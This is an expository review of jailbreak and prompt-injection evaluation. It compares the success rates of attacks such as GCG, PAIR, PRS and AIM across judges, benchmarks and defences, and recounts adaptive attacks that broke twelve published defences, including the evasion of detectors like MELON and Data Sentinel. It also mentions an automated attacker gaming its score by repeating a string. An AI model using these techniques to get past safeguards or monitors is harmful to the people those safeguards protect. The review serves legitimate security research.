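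The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. Averaged over the three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, PAIR had a higher success rate than GCG with the refusal-phrase check (91% to 66%) but a lower one with the Qwen3 judge (21% to 27%). An attack that translates requests into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% with the refusal-phrase check and 2.7% with Qwen3. The team read 50 of Vicuna's answers to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They had no human labels for the rest of the answers, so the Qwen3 figures may not be right.

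Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5.3 million answers and found that they disagreed by up to 25 percentage points on an attack's success rate. They also re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automatic judge had rated o1 as safe on 87.5% of requests and Claude on 78.9%, but human reviewers had put them at 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

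The number of tries matters as well. Testers usually run GCG to the end and try only the final suffix, whereas PAIR succeeds if any of its prompts does. Beyer and colleagues tried GCG's suffix after every step, which helps explain their high figure. Nguyen and colleagues showed how easily this can change a comparison. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites prompts led DeepInception by 32 points when it had up to 25 tries and DeepInception had one. When each had up to five, it trailed by 50 points. (The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.)

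Randomness adds to the spread. Most tests take the model's most probable answer, but deployed chatbots choose their words partly at random. Like Chouldechova and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues broke Llama 2 just by repeating plain requests. Their Qwen3 judge found no jailbreaks when each of 50 requests was tried once, but after 100 tries per request, it found at least one jailbreak for half of them. The judge can be random too. When Monteuuis and colleagues counted a jailbreak only if the judge labeled it harmful ten times in a row, ASRs fell by 12 to 24 points, with PAIR's falling from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they turned off the judge's randomness.

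Finally, the datasets are small. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. With 25 successes out of 50, it runs from about 36% to 64%. Sampling error alone could therefore explain some of the smaller gaps in the GCG table, but not the difference between 91% and 2%.

Because of this spread, even an honest comparison with GCG can mislead. A new attack with an ASR of 60% looks like a major advance if the GCG result used for comparison is 24%, but a failure if it is 88%. Shared software would help, but Beyer and colleagues say researchers often avoid it because it is inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn.

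### Closed models that change

Years later, testers can still download the same copy of Llama 2, but closed models may change without notice. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after JailbreakBench's developers released their attack prompts, "likely due to safety patches". The rate on GPT-3.5 had been between 44% and 50%, depending on the source of the requests.

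GCG needs gradients, so the tests on OpenAI's models replayed suffixes found on an open model. A later tester who replays them and gets a 5% attack success rate can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the published suffixes. PAIR and TAP avoid part of this problem because they write new prompts for each target.

Results from different versions of a closed model can also be hard to compare. Chao and colleagues found that 57% of successful GCG suffixes from Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5, while Mehrotra and colleagues found that only 4 of 50 did. The two teams used different versions of GPT-3.5 as well as different requests and judges, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from the model. A researcher who wants a repeatable result therefore has a good reason to test an old open model, though this doesn't justify using an old attack on it.

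### Code withheld for safety

Researchers may also keep attack code private because others could misuse it, but there is little evidence that this explains the use of early attacks. Official code is available for GCG, PAIR and TAP, and for most of the later attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt. Caution might explain why eight attacks have no usable code, but it is equally possible that researchers never prepared the code for release.

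Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier and call for responsible release practices, but they published the code. Their results suggest that withholding code offers limited protection, since agents rebuilt all eight attacks from the papers to within 12 percentage points of the published attack success rates. Keeping an attack out of circulation would also require leaving important details out of the paper, which would prevent testers from rebuilding it.

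## Shared benchmarks, stored attacks and what authors are rewarded for

Most later jailbreaks have official code, and AI agents can rebuild the others, so a lack of code doesn't explain why researchers still use GCG and PAIR. Shared benchmarks are part of the explanation. Researchers can get comparable figures with little work by reusing the requests, attacks and stored prompts of earlier papers, but those attacks get older every year. Incentives probably also encourage researchers to keep using early attacks, though the evidence for that is less direct.

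### AdvBench

In 2023, Zou and colleagues released GCG together with AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests that a chat model should refuse. AdvBench contains no attacks, but each request comes with the opening phrase that GCG tries to make the model produce, so GCG runs on it without any preparation.

The AdvBench list has well-known faults. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, counted 24 requests about bombs. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, used Google to find answers to half of 20 randomly chosen requests. The requests also state their purpose openly. According to *Behind the Mask* (2025), disguised requests are a harder test because a model can't spot them by their alarming words. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, deliberately chose direct requests because they regard disguise as a jailbreak method that testers should evaluate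 separately. This makes sense for comparing attacks, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the attack or the wording of the request had fooled the model.

Many papers use only 50 of the 520 requests, which PAIR's inventors selected to avoid near-duplicates. *Graph of Attacks* (2025), which introduced a new attack, explains this choice in unusual detail. The team wanted to compare its attack with GCG, but GCG's prompts weren't available and generating them again would have taken too many resources. The papers on PAIR and TAP had already used the 50 requests, and the full list contained duplicates. A team that uses the same requests as PAIR and TAP can most easily compare its attack with those two.

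### HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues created HarmBench to make tests of automated attacks comparable. They found at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers. One setting overlooked in those papers, the length of the answer the model may write, could change the ASR by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed the length at 512 tokens and supplied a trained classifier as the judge. Of its 510 harmful requests, 110 include an image and another 100 come with background text that makes them hard to answer with a search engine.

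The benchmark shipped with 18 attacks from 12 papers. For text, they included:

- GCG in three versions, along with AutoPrompt and three other token-search methods
- PAIR, and TAP in two versions
- AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten prompts with a genetic algorithm
- PAP, which rewrites requests using techniques of persuasion
- a collection of handwritten jailbreaks, and the plain request with no attack at all.

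This list was up to date in February 2024, since it included PAP, which had appeared that year. The results also gave good reason to test with several attacks, because every attack had a low ASR on at least one model and every model did badly against at least one attack.

### JailbreakBench and replayed prompts

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes stored attacks more. Many researchers had kept their attack prompts private, so others couldn't check the results. JailbreakBench provides a public archive of prompts, answers and verdicts, with a leaderboard built on RobustBench's code. Its 100 harmful requests include 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it. It also includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics to detect models that refuse too often. Each harmful request again comes with a target phrase of the kind GCG needs.

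The version published in December 2024 stored prompts from four attacks: GCG, PAIR, a handwritten role-play template called AIM, and PRS, the random-search attack that did so well in the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues. To test a defence, a researcher can replay the prompts that worked on the undefended model.

Replaying a stored attack reveals little about a defence if the attack was weak to begin with. GCG broke Llama 2 on only 3% of the requests, so even a defence that did nothing would show an ASR of about 3% in a replay. PRS broke it on 90%, so a low ASR is much stronger evidence that a defence works when the stored prompts came from PRS.

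Replaying stored prompts, even strong ones, tests only whether the defence stops those exact prompts. One of JailbreakBench's simple defences replaces each word with a synonym 5% of the time, and no stored attack succeeded against it on more than 24% of requests. But nobody had designed those prompts to work after a few words were replaced, and an attacker who knew about the defence could search for prompts that did.

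Chao and colleagues called replaying stored attacks possibly the simplest type of evaluation, and wrote that a proper test needs attacks tailored to the defence. They left attack implementations out of their standard for that reason. Still, JailbreakBench's archive makes a replay very easy, while a tailored attack takes as much work as before. Like AutoAttack, the benchmark gave authors a convenient minimum that they could mistake for a full test.

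### R2D2, a model trained against GCG

HarmBench also came with a defended model, and what happened to it is the clearest example of overfitting to a single attack. The defence, R2D2, applies adversarial training to a language model. GCG needs about 20 minutes to write one prompt for a model of this size, which is too slow to start afresh at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 unfinished attack prompts and improved them as training went on. Each of the 500 training steps worked like this:

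1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and run five steps of GCG on each, against the current version of the model.
2. Adjust the model so that these prompts are less likely to produce GCG's target phrase and more likely to produce a fixed refusal.
3. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model stays useful.

The training reset a fifth of the pool every 50 steps. It used 20,000 GCG steps in total, the same number as in 40 standard runs, and took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

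Two losses do the work in the second step. For an attack prompt x they are

L(away) = −log(1 − p(target | x))

L(toward) = −log p(refusal | x)

If the model gives the target phrase a probability of 60%, the first loss is 0.92. At 1% the loss is only 0.01, so lowering the probability further barely reduces it. GCG tries to raise the same probability that this loss pushes down, so testing R2D2 with GCG is close to testing it on the task it was trained on.

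GCG's attack success rate (ASR) was 5.9% on R2D2, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B and 30.2% on Llama 2 13B, which had been the hardest models to break. R2D2 also had the third-lowest average ASR over all the attacks. But Mazeika and colleagues reported that the improvement was smaller against PAIR, TAP and another attack that worked differently from GCG, and they suggested that training might need several kinds of attack.

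Two months later, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) introduced PRS, an attack that got R2D2 to comply with all 50 of the AdvBench requests that PAIR's inventors had selected. GPT-4 judged the responses, and only its top score counted as a success.

Most of the adapting was in PRS's handwritten template. For most models the template is a set of rules for the answer, but R2D2 was very sensitive to a template that shows the model an example of bad behaviour to imitate. On Llama 2 7B, the rules alone never worked. Adding random search raised the ASR to about 50%, and starting the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%.

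PRS and GCG both try to make the model start its answer by agreeing to the request. R2D2 therefore most likely collapsed because it had learned to refuse prompts that looked like GCG's, rather than harmful requests in general. Classifiers trained on FGSM images can fail in the same way.

With 50 successes out of 50, the true success rate on similar requests could be as low as about 93%, which doesn't change the verdict. Andriushchenko and colleagues also developed their attack on the same models and requests they reported on. That would be a serious fault in a test of a defence, but it matters much less for an attack because each success still proves that the request is breakable.

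Relying on a single attack was a bigger problem than GCG's age. The best earlier result that Andriushchenko and colleagues cite against R2D2 is a 61% success rate, about ten times GCG's 5.9%, though it may have been measured on different requests and with a different judge. Anyone who had tried more than one of the published attacks could have seen that 5.9% was far too low.

### Which attacks recent papers use

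HarmBench's original list is now almost three years old. According to Fang and colleagues, new attacks reach the existing frameworks weeks or months late because engineers have to read each paper, rewrite its attack to fit the framework and check the results. In July 2026 they described the lack of newly published attacks as a persistent gap in jailbreak benchmarks. JailbreakBench tried to avoid this bottleneck by letting anyone submit prompts. Its maintainers promised the necessary updates but expected other researchers to do much of the work.

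Authors don't have to wait for a benchmark, and some recent tests use attacks older than either list. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applied six fixed templates to every request, including AIM and DAN, a role-play prompt that ChatGPT users were sharing by February 2023. By contrast, the industry benchmark *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) uses twelve published attacks but doesn't disclose which ones.

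The table compares these two with four other evaluations from 2025 and 2026. They are not a random sample, and most compare attacks or judges instead of proposing a defence. They show the reasons researchers give, but not how often developers of new defences make the same choices.

| Evaluation | Attacks | Reason for choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* | Six fixed templates, including AIM and DAN | They represent different categories |
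| Huang and colleagues | Ten, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP | Each represents its category |
| Chu and colleagues | 17, including AIM, GCG, PAIR, TAP and PRS | They represent six categories |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Attacks from 2023 and 2024, including GCG and PAIR | They differ in style of answer and in cost |
| Fang and colleagues | 30 from 2023 to 2025 | Their papers report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench |
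| Maple and colleagues | Twelve, undisclosed | Each of eight categories has at least one |

The researchers in the table usually chose attacks to represent the different types, and none chose them because they were the strongest available. An old, familiar attack can represent its type well. Old attacks even helped Nguyen and colleagues, who were studying how measurement choices change the results, because familiar attacks have many published results to compare. Choosing old attacks is harder to justify when the aim is to find out whether a model is safe.

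An old template like AIM can fail badly as a test. In experiments by Chu and colleagues, it succeeded on 99% of questions on GPT-3.5 and on none on Llama 3.1. Yet Llama 3.1 gave a forbidden answer to 39% of the same questions when they were asked without a jailbreak. Adding AIM made the model less likely to give a forbidden answer, presumably because it had learned to recognise the template. A defence tested on such a model with AIM alone would look perfect whether or not it worked.

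Newer collections of known attacks may have a milder form of this problem. Maple and colleagues measure what they call the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-answer rate on plain requests − safe-answer rate under attack

Across eight open models, the share of unsafe answers rose under attack from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. But the gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models and about zero for the five larger ones, three of which gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations, including real robustness, failure to understand the altered requests, errors by the judge and refusal of anything that looks like a jailbreak. If the last explanation is right, the larger models may still be open to attacks that look different.

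### What authors gain from old attacks

A new defence has to compare well with earlier ones, and the comparison is fair only if all of them are tested against the same attacks. Suppose a team compares its defence with five earlier ones on four attacks, which takes 24 results. If earlier papers already report results for the other five against those attacks, the team can copy 20 results and has to produce only four.

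Adding one newer attack then takes six more runs, because nobody has tried it on the older defences. A run of GCG on a small model takes an estimated 50 hours, so six runs at that rate would take 300 hours of computing. The team also has to get five other groups' code to work. Copying published figures is risky, because those for GCG on a single model range from 2% to 91%. But it is quick, and reviewers can see at once that the new defence has the lowest number in the column.

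A stronger attack that breaks the defence may also make months of the team's work unpublishable, while one that fails only adds a row to a table in the paper. Whether authors reason this way is hard to establish, because papers don't list the attacks their authors decided not to try.

Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that security research rewards attacks more than defences. Zhang classified 1,162 works cited in 16 review papers and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further set of survey papers, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. These ratios depend heavily on the choice of review papers, since a review of black-box attacks will naturally cite attacks. They also can't show how many defence papers peer reviewers rejected.

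The argument about unequal standards is more useful here. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work across many models, datasets and attacks adapted to it, without making the model less useful. Even then, a later paper can overturn the result. Zhang concludes that defences are penalised for being incomplete "in a way attacks are not".

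Part of this inequality is unavoidable, because failed attacks can't prove that a model is safe. Equal standards would mean accepting weaker evidence for safety. But an attack paper usually claims to beat earlier attacks, and reviewers could fairly demand more support for that claim, such as a comparison with a properly tuned version of GCG at equal compute.

It isn't obvious how strict standards affect which attacks authors use to test their defences. Authors have to run adaptive attacks if reviewers insist on them, but if reviewers only want a long table of familiar names, authors have good reason to fill it with attacks they expect their defences to survive. Zhang cites earlier reviews that criticise weak and non-adaptive evaluations, which suggests that the strict standard often isn't applied in practice. None of this shows that authors avoid strong attacks deliberately.

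Researchers who develop a new attack also benefit from old ones, because they need an established attack to beat. GCG with default settings is well known and beatable, so researchers can use it to report a low ASR for a new defence or a large improvement for a new attack. This convenience probably keeps GCG in use as much as any wish to hide a weakness does.

Mazeika and colleagues advertised R2D2's record against GCG, but they were also open about its weaknesses. They tested it with many other attacks, reported the weaker results and released the model for others to attack. Benchmark builders have different incentives from people who only build defences, because a benchmark gains reputation when others use it to find failures.

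### What fixed attacks are good for

Fixed attacks are better than new ones for some purposes. If a developer replays the same prompts on each version of a model with the same judge, a rise in the ASR points to a change in the model rather than the test. Software engineers call this regression testing, which checks that an update has not brought back an old fault. Replaying a stored GCG prompt also takes one query instead of a full search. And since many real attackers copy prompts from the internet, a model that fails on a famous one needs fixing regardless of how it performs against newer attacks.

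Old attacks can also work where a newer attack fails. Chu and colleagues ran their 17 attacks on 160 forbidden questions, first without defences and then with eight defences. PRS was the strongest attack on undefended models, with an ASR of 100% on DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Prompt-Guard, a small filter from Meta that looks for jailbreaks in the user's prompt, reduced PRS's average ASR to zero. The table gives average ASRs in per cent.

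| Attack | Year | No added defence | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 2024 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| TAP | 2023 | 65 | 59 | 19 |
| PAIR | 2023 | 64 | 56 | 16 |
| DrAttack | 2024 | 63 | 57 | 36 |
| AIM | 2023 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | 2023 | 57 | 12 | 2 |
| COLD-Attack | 2024 | 45 | 39 | 17 |

(The averages for GCG and COLD-Attack cover only the five models whose gradients were available.)

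A filter can learn to spot PRS's template, but PAIR and TAP write a new prompt each time. DrAttack, which swaps suspicious phrases for harmless-looking ones, held up best. A developer who tested the filtered models only with PRS, the newest and strongest attack on paper, would have seen a perfect score. COLD-Attack, a successor to GCG, did worse than GCG on undefended models but much better behind the filters, so which of the two is stronger depends on the defence.

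These figures have two weaknesses. Chu and colleagues ran the attacks on the defended models with the same settings as before, so the zero for PRS applies only to its usual template. An adapted version might do much better, as it did against the filter of Boreiko and colleagues. The figures for PAIR and TAP may overstate how well those attacks work. The undefended models answered 42% of the questions with no jailbreak, and more than three quarters in six of the 16 categories, such as political campaigning and adult content. Some of the 16% and 19% that survived all eight defences may be questions that needed no jailbreak.

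Public prompts become less useful as tests over time. HarmBench's prompts have been available since 26 February 2024, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Chao and colleagues hoped that developers would train on theirs, which they thought would make models safer. Such training may well do so, but afterwards the same prompts can no longer measure how the model handles an attack it hasn't seen.

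Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret partly to make it harder for developers to train on the exact prompts, though authorised auditors can still inspect them. But the attacks come from published papers, practitioners' reports and submissions, so developers can train on the originals. Most readers also can't tell whether the twelve attacks date from 2023 or 2026, which is the first thing they would want to know about a good score.

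Another solution is to keep changing the list of attacks. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's purchases change. It suggests new rounds every few months, like those in competitions for bug-finding software. When statisticians change a price basket, they usually price the old and new baskets over the same period so they can join the two series. Jailbreak testers could similarly run last year's attacks alongside this year's and report the two results separately. The old attacks would show whether a model had become more vulnerable to them, and the new ones would better indicate how it would fare against a current attacker.

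## Published language-model defences attacked again

A fixed list of attacks can miss an almost total failure of a defence. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In the cases that can be checked, better algorithms explain little of the gap. More of it came from searching for inputs that worked on the particular model, which most of the original tests had done weakly or not at all.

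### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Each attack repeats four steps: propose some prompts, score how well they do against the defended model, select the most promising, and use them to update the next proposals. GCG, PAIR and TAP all fit this pattern. The team ran it in four ways:

- Gradients: GCG as originally published, against one defence only, because the team considers gradient attacks on text unreliable.
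- Reinforcement learning: an attacker model writes a prompt, sees the answer and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It does this in 32 separate sessions per case, and training adjusts its weights towards whatever scored well. The attacker model also gets the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence.
- Search: Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, and a program keeps a varied pool of the best ones. Each case gets at most 800 queries.
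- People: more than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

Attempts in the search attack are hard to score. If the score records only success or failure, nearly all early attempts look equally bad, and the search has no basis for choosing which to improve. The team therefore had another model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Automatic scores can also mislead. In one test, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score just by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The team checked all its successful attacks by hand.

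### Results for the twelve defences

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds an optimised safety prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that scan text for attacks.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, hidden instructions probably caused it.

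The team tested eight of the twelve on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, calendars and messages while exposed to hidden instructions meant to divert it. AgentDojo includes only static attacks. The table shows the ASR, in per cent, on 80 cases, first for AgentDojo's standard static attack and then for the search attack. MetaSecAlign has a column because it is a retrained version of Llama 3.3.

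| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 to 100 | 0 to 75 | 35 to 100 | 5 to 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 to 99 | 0 to 47 | 28 to 99 | 1 to 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 to 95 | 0 to 69 | 25 to 100 | 4 to 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 to 90 | 0 to 81 | 31 to 94 | 6 to 94 |
| PromptGuard | 26 to 94 | 0 to 75 | 35 to 99 | 4 to 95 |
| Model Armor | 28 to 90 | 0 to 56 | 33 to 82 | 4 to 82 |
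| PIGuard | 0 to 71 | 0 to 49 | 1 to 61 | 0 to 64 |
| MELON | 0 to 89 | 0 to 71 | 23 to 95 | 0 to 84 |

The team measured the static figures itself. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on AgentDojo, close to the 5% here and far below 96%.

The other four defences did no better. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The new attack also got past Data Sentinel every time, although the defence's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. It made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as an undefended model.

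The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it couldn't show whether a defence was useful on that model.

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it blocked so much legitimate work that the share of ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small advantage if they were tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

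They also conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness, which is too strong for GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate on that model from 75% to 47%. They ran the search only once per case, and its results vary a lot between runs, so the true effect may be smaller, but chance probably doesn't explain the whole 28-point drop.

### An old attack on a wider range of tasks

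Some defences looked strong because their developers had tested very few attacker goals. StruQ and SecAlign are similar defences that train a model to ignore instructions inside data. The original tests mostly checked whether an attacker could make the model print one particular word. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) kept GCG as the attack but tested varied goals, such as making the model classify spam or answer exam questions. The table shows how well the defended models carried out the attacker's task, from 0 to 1.

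| Test | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| GCG in the original papers, mostly one goal | 0.04 | 0 |
| GCG, seven language tasks | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| The same, adapted to the defence | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| GCG, exam questions | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| The same, adapted to the defence | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The adapted attack imitates the special markers that both defences use to separate instructions from data. For StruQ, it added 0.20 on the language tasks, after the wider test had already added 0.76. The 0.76 figure is rough because the original experiments may have differed in other ways. The samples are also small, with 50 cases for the language tasks and 25 for the exam questions. The team ran everything on one workstation graphics card with 24 GB of memory, so cost does little to justify the narrower test.

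OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini to rank its developer's instructions above those in other text, a method called the instruction hierarchy. This deployed defence failed against a handwritten attack that combines several older tricks and uses no search. The attack scored 0.68 on the language tasks and 0.75 on the exam questions.

A detector can also score well on a metric and still miss many attacks. Attention Tracker had a perfect score on a measure of how well it ranks attacks above harmless text. But a detector needs a cut-off to decide what to flag, and with the one it used, Attention Tracker missed 69% of the attacks on exam questions. An attack adapted to it evaded detection every time.

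Weak comparisons also hid how much the defences reduced answer quality. StruQ and SecAlign had compared their models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model and found no loss of quality. When Jia and colleagues instead compared each model with its undefended version, an automatic judge preferred StruQ's answers only 22% of the time and SecAlign's 36%.

### Algorithm, compute or adaptation

Nasr and colleagues directly compared an old algorithm with a new one only on the RPO defence. GCG, from 2023, broke it 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning 98%. Nobody ran PAIR or TAP against the other defences with the same attacker model and budget, so it is unknown how much the search algorithm contributed there. The team doubts that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much.

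Much of the gain that seems to come from adapting an attack to a defence comes from adapting it to the model. With no defence in place, moving from the static attack to the search raised the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 100%, and all of that gain came from trying prompts on Gemini and improving them.

Giving the attacker model a description of MELON raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.3 from 76% to 95%. The search reached 76% without the description because it happened to find prompts that triggered the action only in the real run. With the description, the attacker model quickly learned to write instructions that applied only to the user's task.

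Successful searches usually needed far fewer queries than the limit of 800. Their median was 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, and it exceeded 90, the most that PAIR normally sends, for only two of the 32 combinations in the table. But the attacker model was much more expensive, since PAIR's original tests used small models from 2023 and this search used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its maximum reasoning budget. A tester who ran the original PAIR could therefore send as many queries and still get a much weaker attack.

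More tries can raise the attack success rate (ASR) even if the attacker learns nothing from them. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested agents in 21 scenarios, using the same attacker models and scoring throughout. The ASR was 0–1% on the first try and 8.3–19.0% after up to 15 rounds, in which the attacker could read earlier replies and adapt. But if each try had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 tries would succeed 14% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a single-try test is far too weak, but not how much the attackers gained from reading the replies.

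### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues could compare human contestants with the search attack on 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This compares a single run of the search, without restarts, with the combined attempts of what might be hundreds of people per scenario. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. An expert is therefore about as good as the search, and a large group of people is much better than either. Running the search several times would probably narrow the gap.

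The 100% figure also doesn't mean that the defences were easy to beat. On one pairing of tasks, the share of contestants' submissions that worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4% when the organisers added MELON. Other defences seemed to make attacks easier. With PromptGuard, the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter can't plausibly help an attacker that much, so the rise probably reflects differences in who submitted which prompts. The contestants didn't know whether a defence was present, and some may have sent the same prompt many times.

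### Why text has no equivalent of PGD

Javier Rando and three colleagues explain in *Position* (ICML 2026) why nobody has built an equivalent of PGD for text.

An attack on an image needs the limit ε on how much the image can change, because turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog would change the right answer. A jailbreak has no such natural limit, because instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever prompt produced them. The attacker may use a story, a long conversation or a page of gibberish, and attacks that use different kinds of text are hard to compare.

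The attacker also lacks a good loss function. Harm is hard to express as a number, so automated attacks optimise substitutes, such as GCG's target of making the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Gradients are a poor guide even to these substitutes. Rando and colleagues say that many of the best attacks use persuasion, role-play or long conversations, which people invent and which are hard to optimise automatically.

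The lack of a PGD equivalent for language models affects defences as well as tests. Without one to supply strong new attacks during training, developers mostly train on attacks they already know about, as R2D2's developers did with GCG.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to stop than attacks on images, since a model only has to withhold certain information in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but say this shows progress against average attacks, not the worst ones.

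Rando and colleagues may be a little too pessimistic about automation. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 80% of the time on most combinations of model and defence, even without tuned settings. But it still missed nearly a third of the contest scenarios, so surviving it is much weaker evidence of robustness than surviving PGD. Rando and colleagues suggest that scientific work should focus on smaller, precisely defined problems, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. The limit on unusual text that Boreiko and colleagues proposed is one such attempt.

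### Whether the attackers had it too easy

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers a large budget to test whether each defence works. They think a defence offers no real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within a day. This standard is too strict for some purposes, since a defence that makes attacks require more resources will deter some attackers. That objection matters little for the search attacks, because most of the successful ones took few queries. It matters more for reinforcement learning, which requires an attacker to train a capable model that has no safety training of its own.

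The attackers' search also used each filter's confidence score, which someone sending a malicious email to a stranger's assistant would not see. However, three of the four filters are public, so that person could practise on private copies of those.

Readers can't use the scores to rank the defences, because the team used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences. Circuit Breakers' 100% and PIGuard's 71%, for example, come from unrelated tests. The team acknowledges this. It doesn't weaken the main finding, which depends on comparing each defence with its own earlier results. The twelve defences are also not a random sample, because the team chose them to cover a range of techniques.

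Expert labour is a more serious obstacle for small research groups, but attacks may be starting to require less of it. To adapt the search to MELON, the team simulated an attacker with full knowledge of the paper and code, and the attacker model did the rest of the adaptation. The reinforcement-learning attacker likewise started from the methods section of each paper. The agent-designed attacks in *Claudini* also suggest that the need for expert labour is falling. Nasr and colleagues also advise authors to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, and to release it in a form that others can easily query.

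Static tests have continued anyway. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, appeared eleven months after the twelve-defence study. It draws its attacks from a fixed set of six types, and the attacker gets no feedback and doesn't adapt. *PIDS-Bench* explicitly leaves adaptive attackers outside its scope.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues for agents that run shell commands, builds its attacks from templates for 56 scenarios. Stricter instructions in the prompt cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but reduced usefulness by an amount that varied between models. Given how the prompting defences fared against the search attack, an attacker who adapted to these instructions would probably succeed more than 14.3% of the time.

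### Defences against harmful fine-tuning

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can train it further, and a short run on harmful examples can undo its refusals. Several defences try to prevent this, either by making such training ineffective or by making it ruin the model's general abilities.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen of these defences and found that their developers generally tested them against a fixed training run. It then tested six of them on four open models by training for longer. The attack used no knowledge of the defence and ran for 3,375 training steps, or three passes through 9,000 harmful questions and answers. Repeating it at three learning rates gave 72 runs on defended models.

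In all 72, the model gave more harmful answers at the end than at its release. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average increase was 0.372 and the smallest was 0.022. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

One combination held up, the VAA defence applied to the Zephyr model, with harmfulness staying at or below 0.069 throughout. VAA also made Zephyr worse at ordinary tasks. Before the attack, the defended model scored 0.425 on general tests, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. In some other runs, the attacker got a harmful model that had lost much of its ability, which counts as a partial success for the defence.

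Only the attack's length changed, so adaptation can't explain these failures. The extra length may not explain all of them either, because in most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once and tested fewer than half of the defences they surveyed, so they can't show that all fifteen fail.

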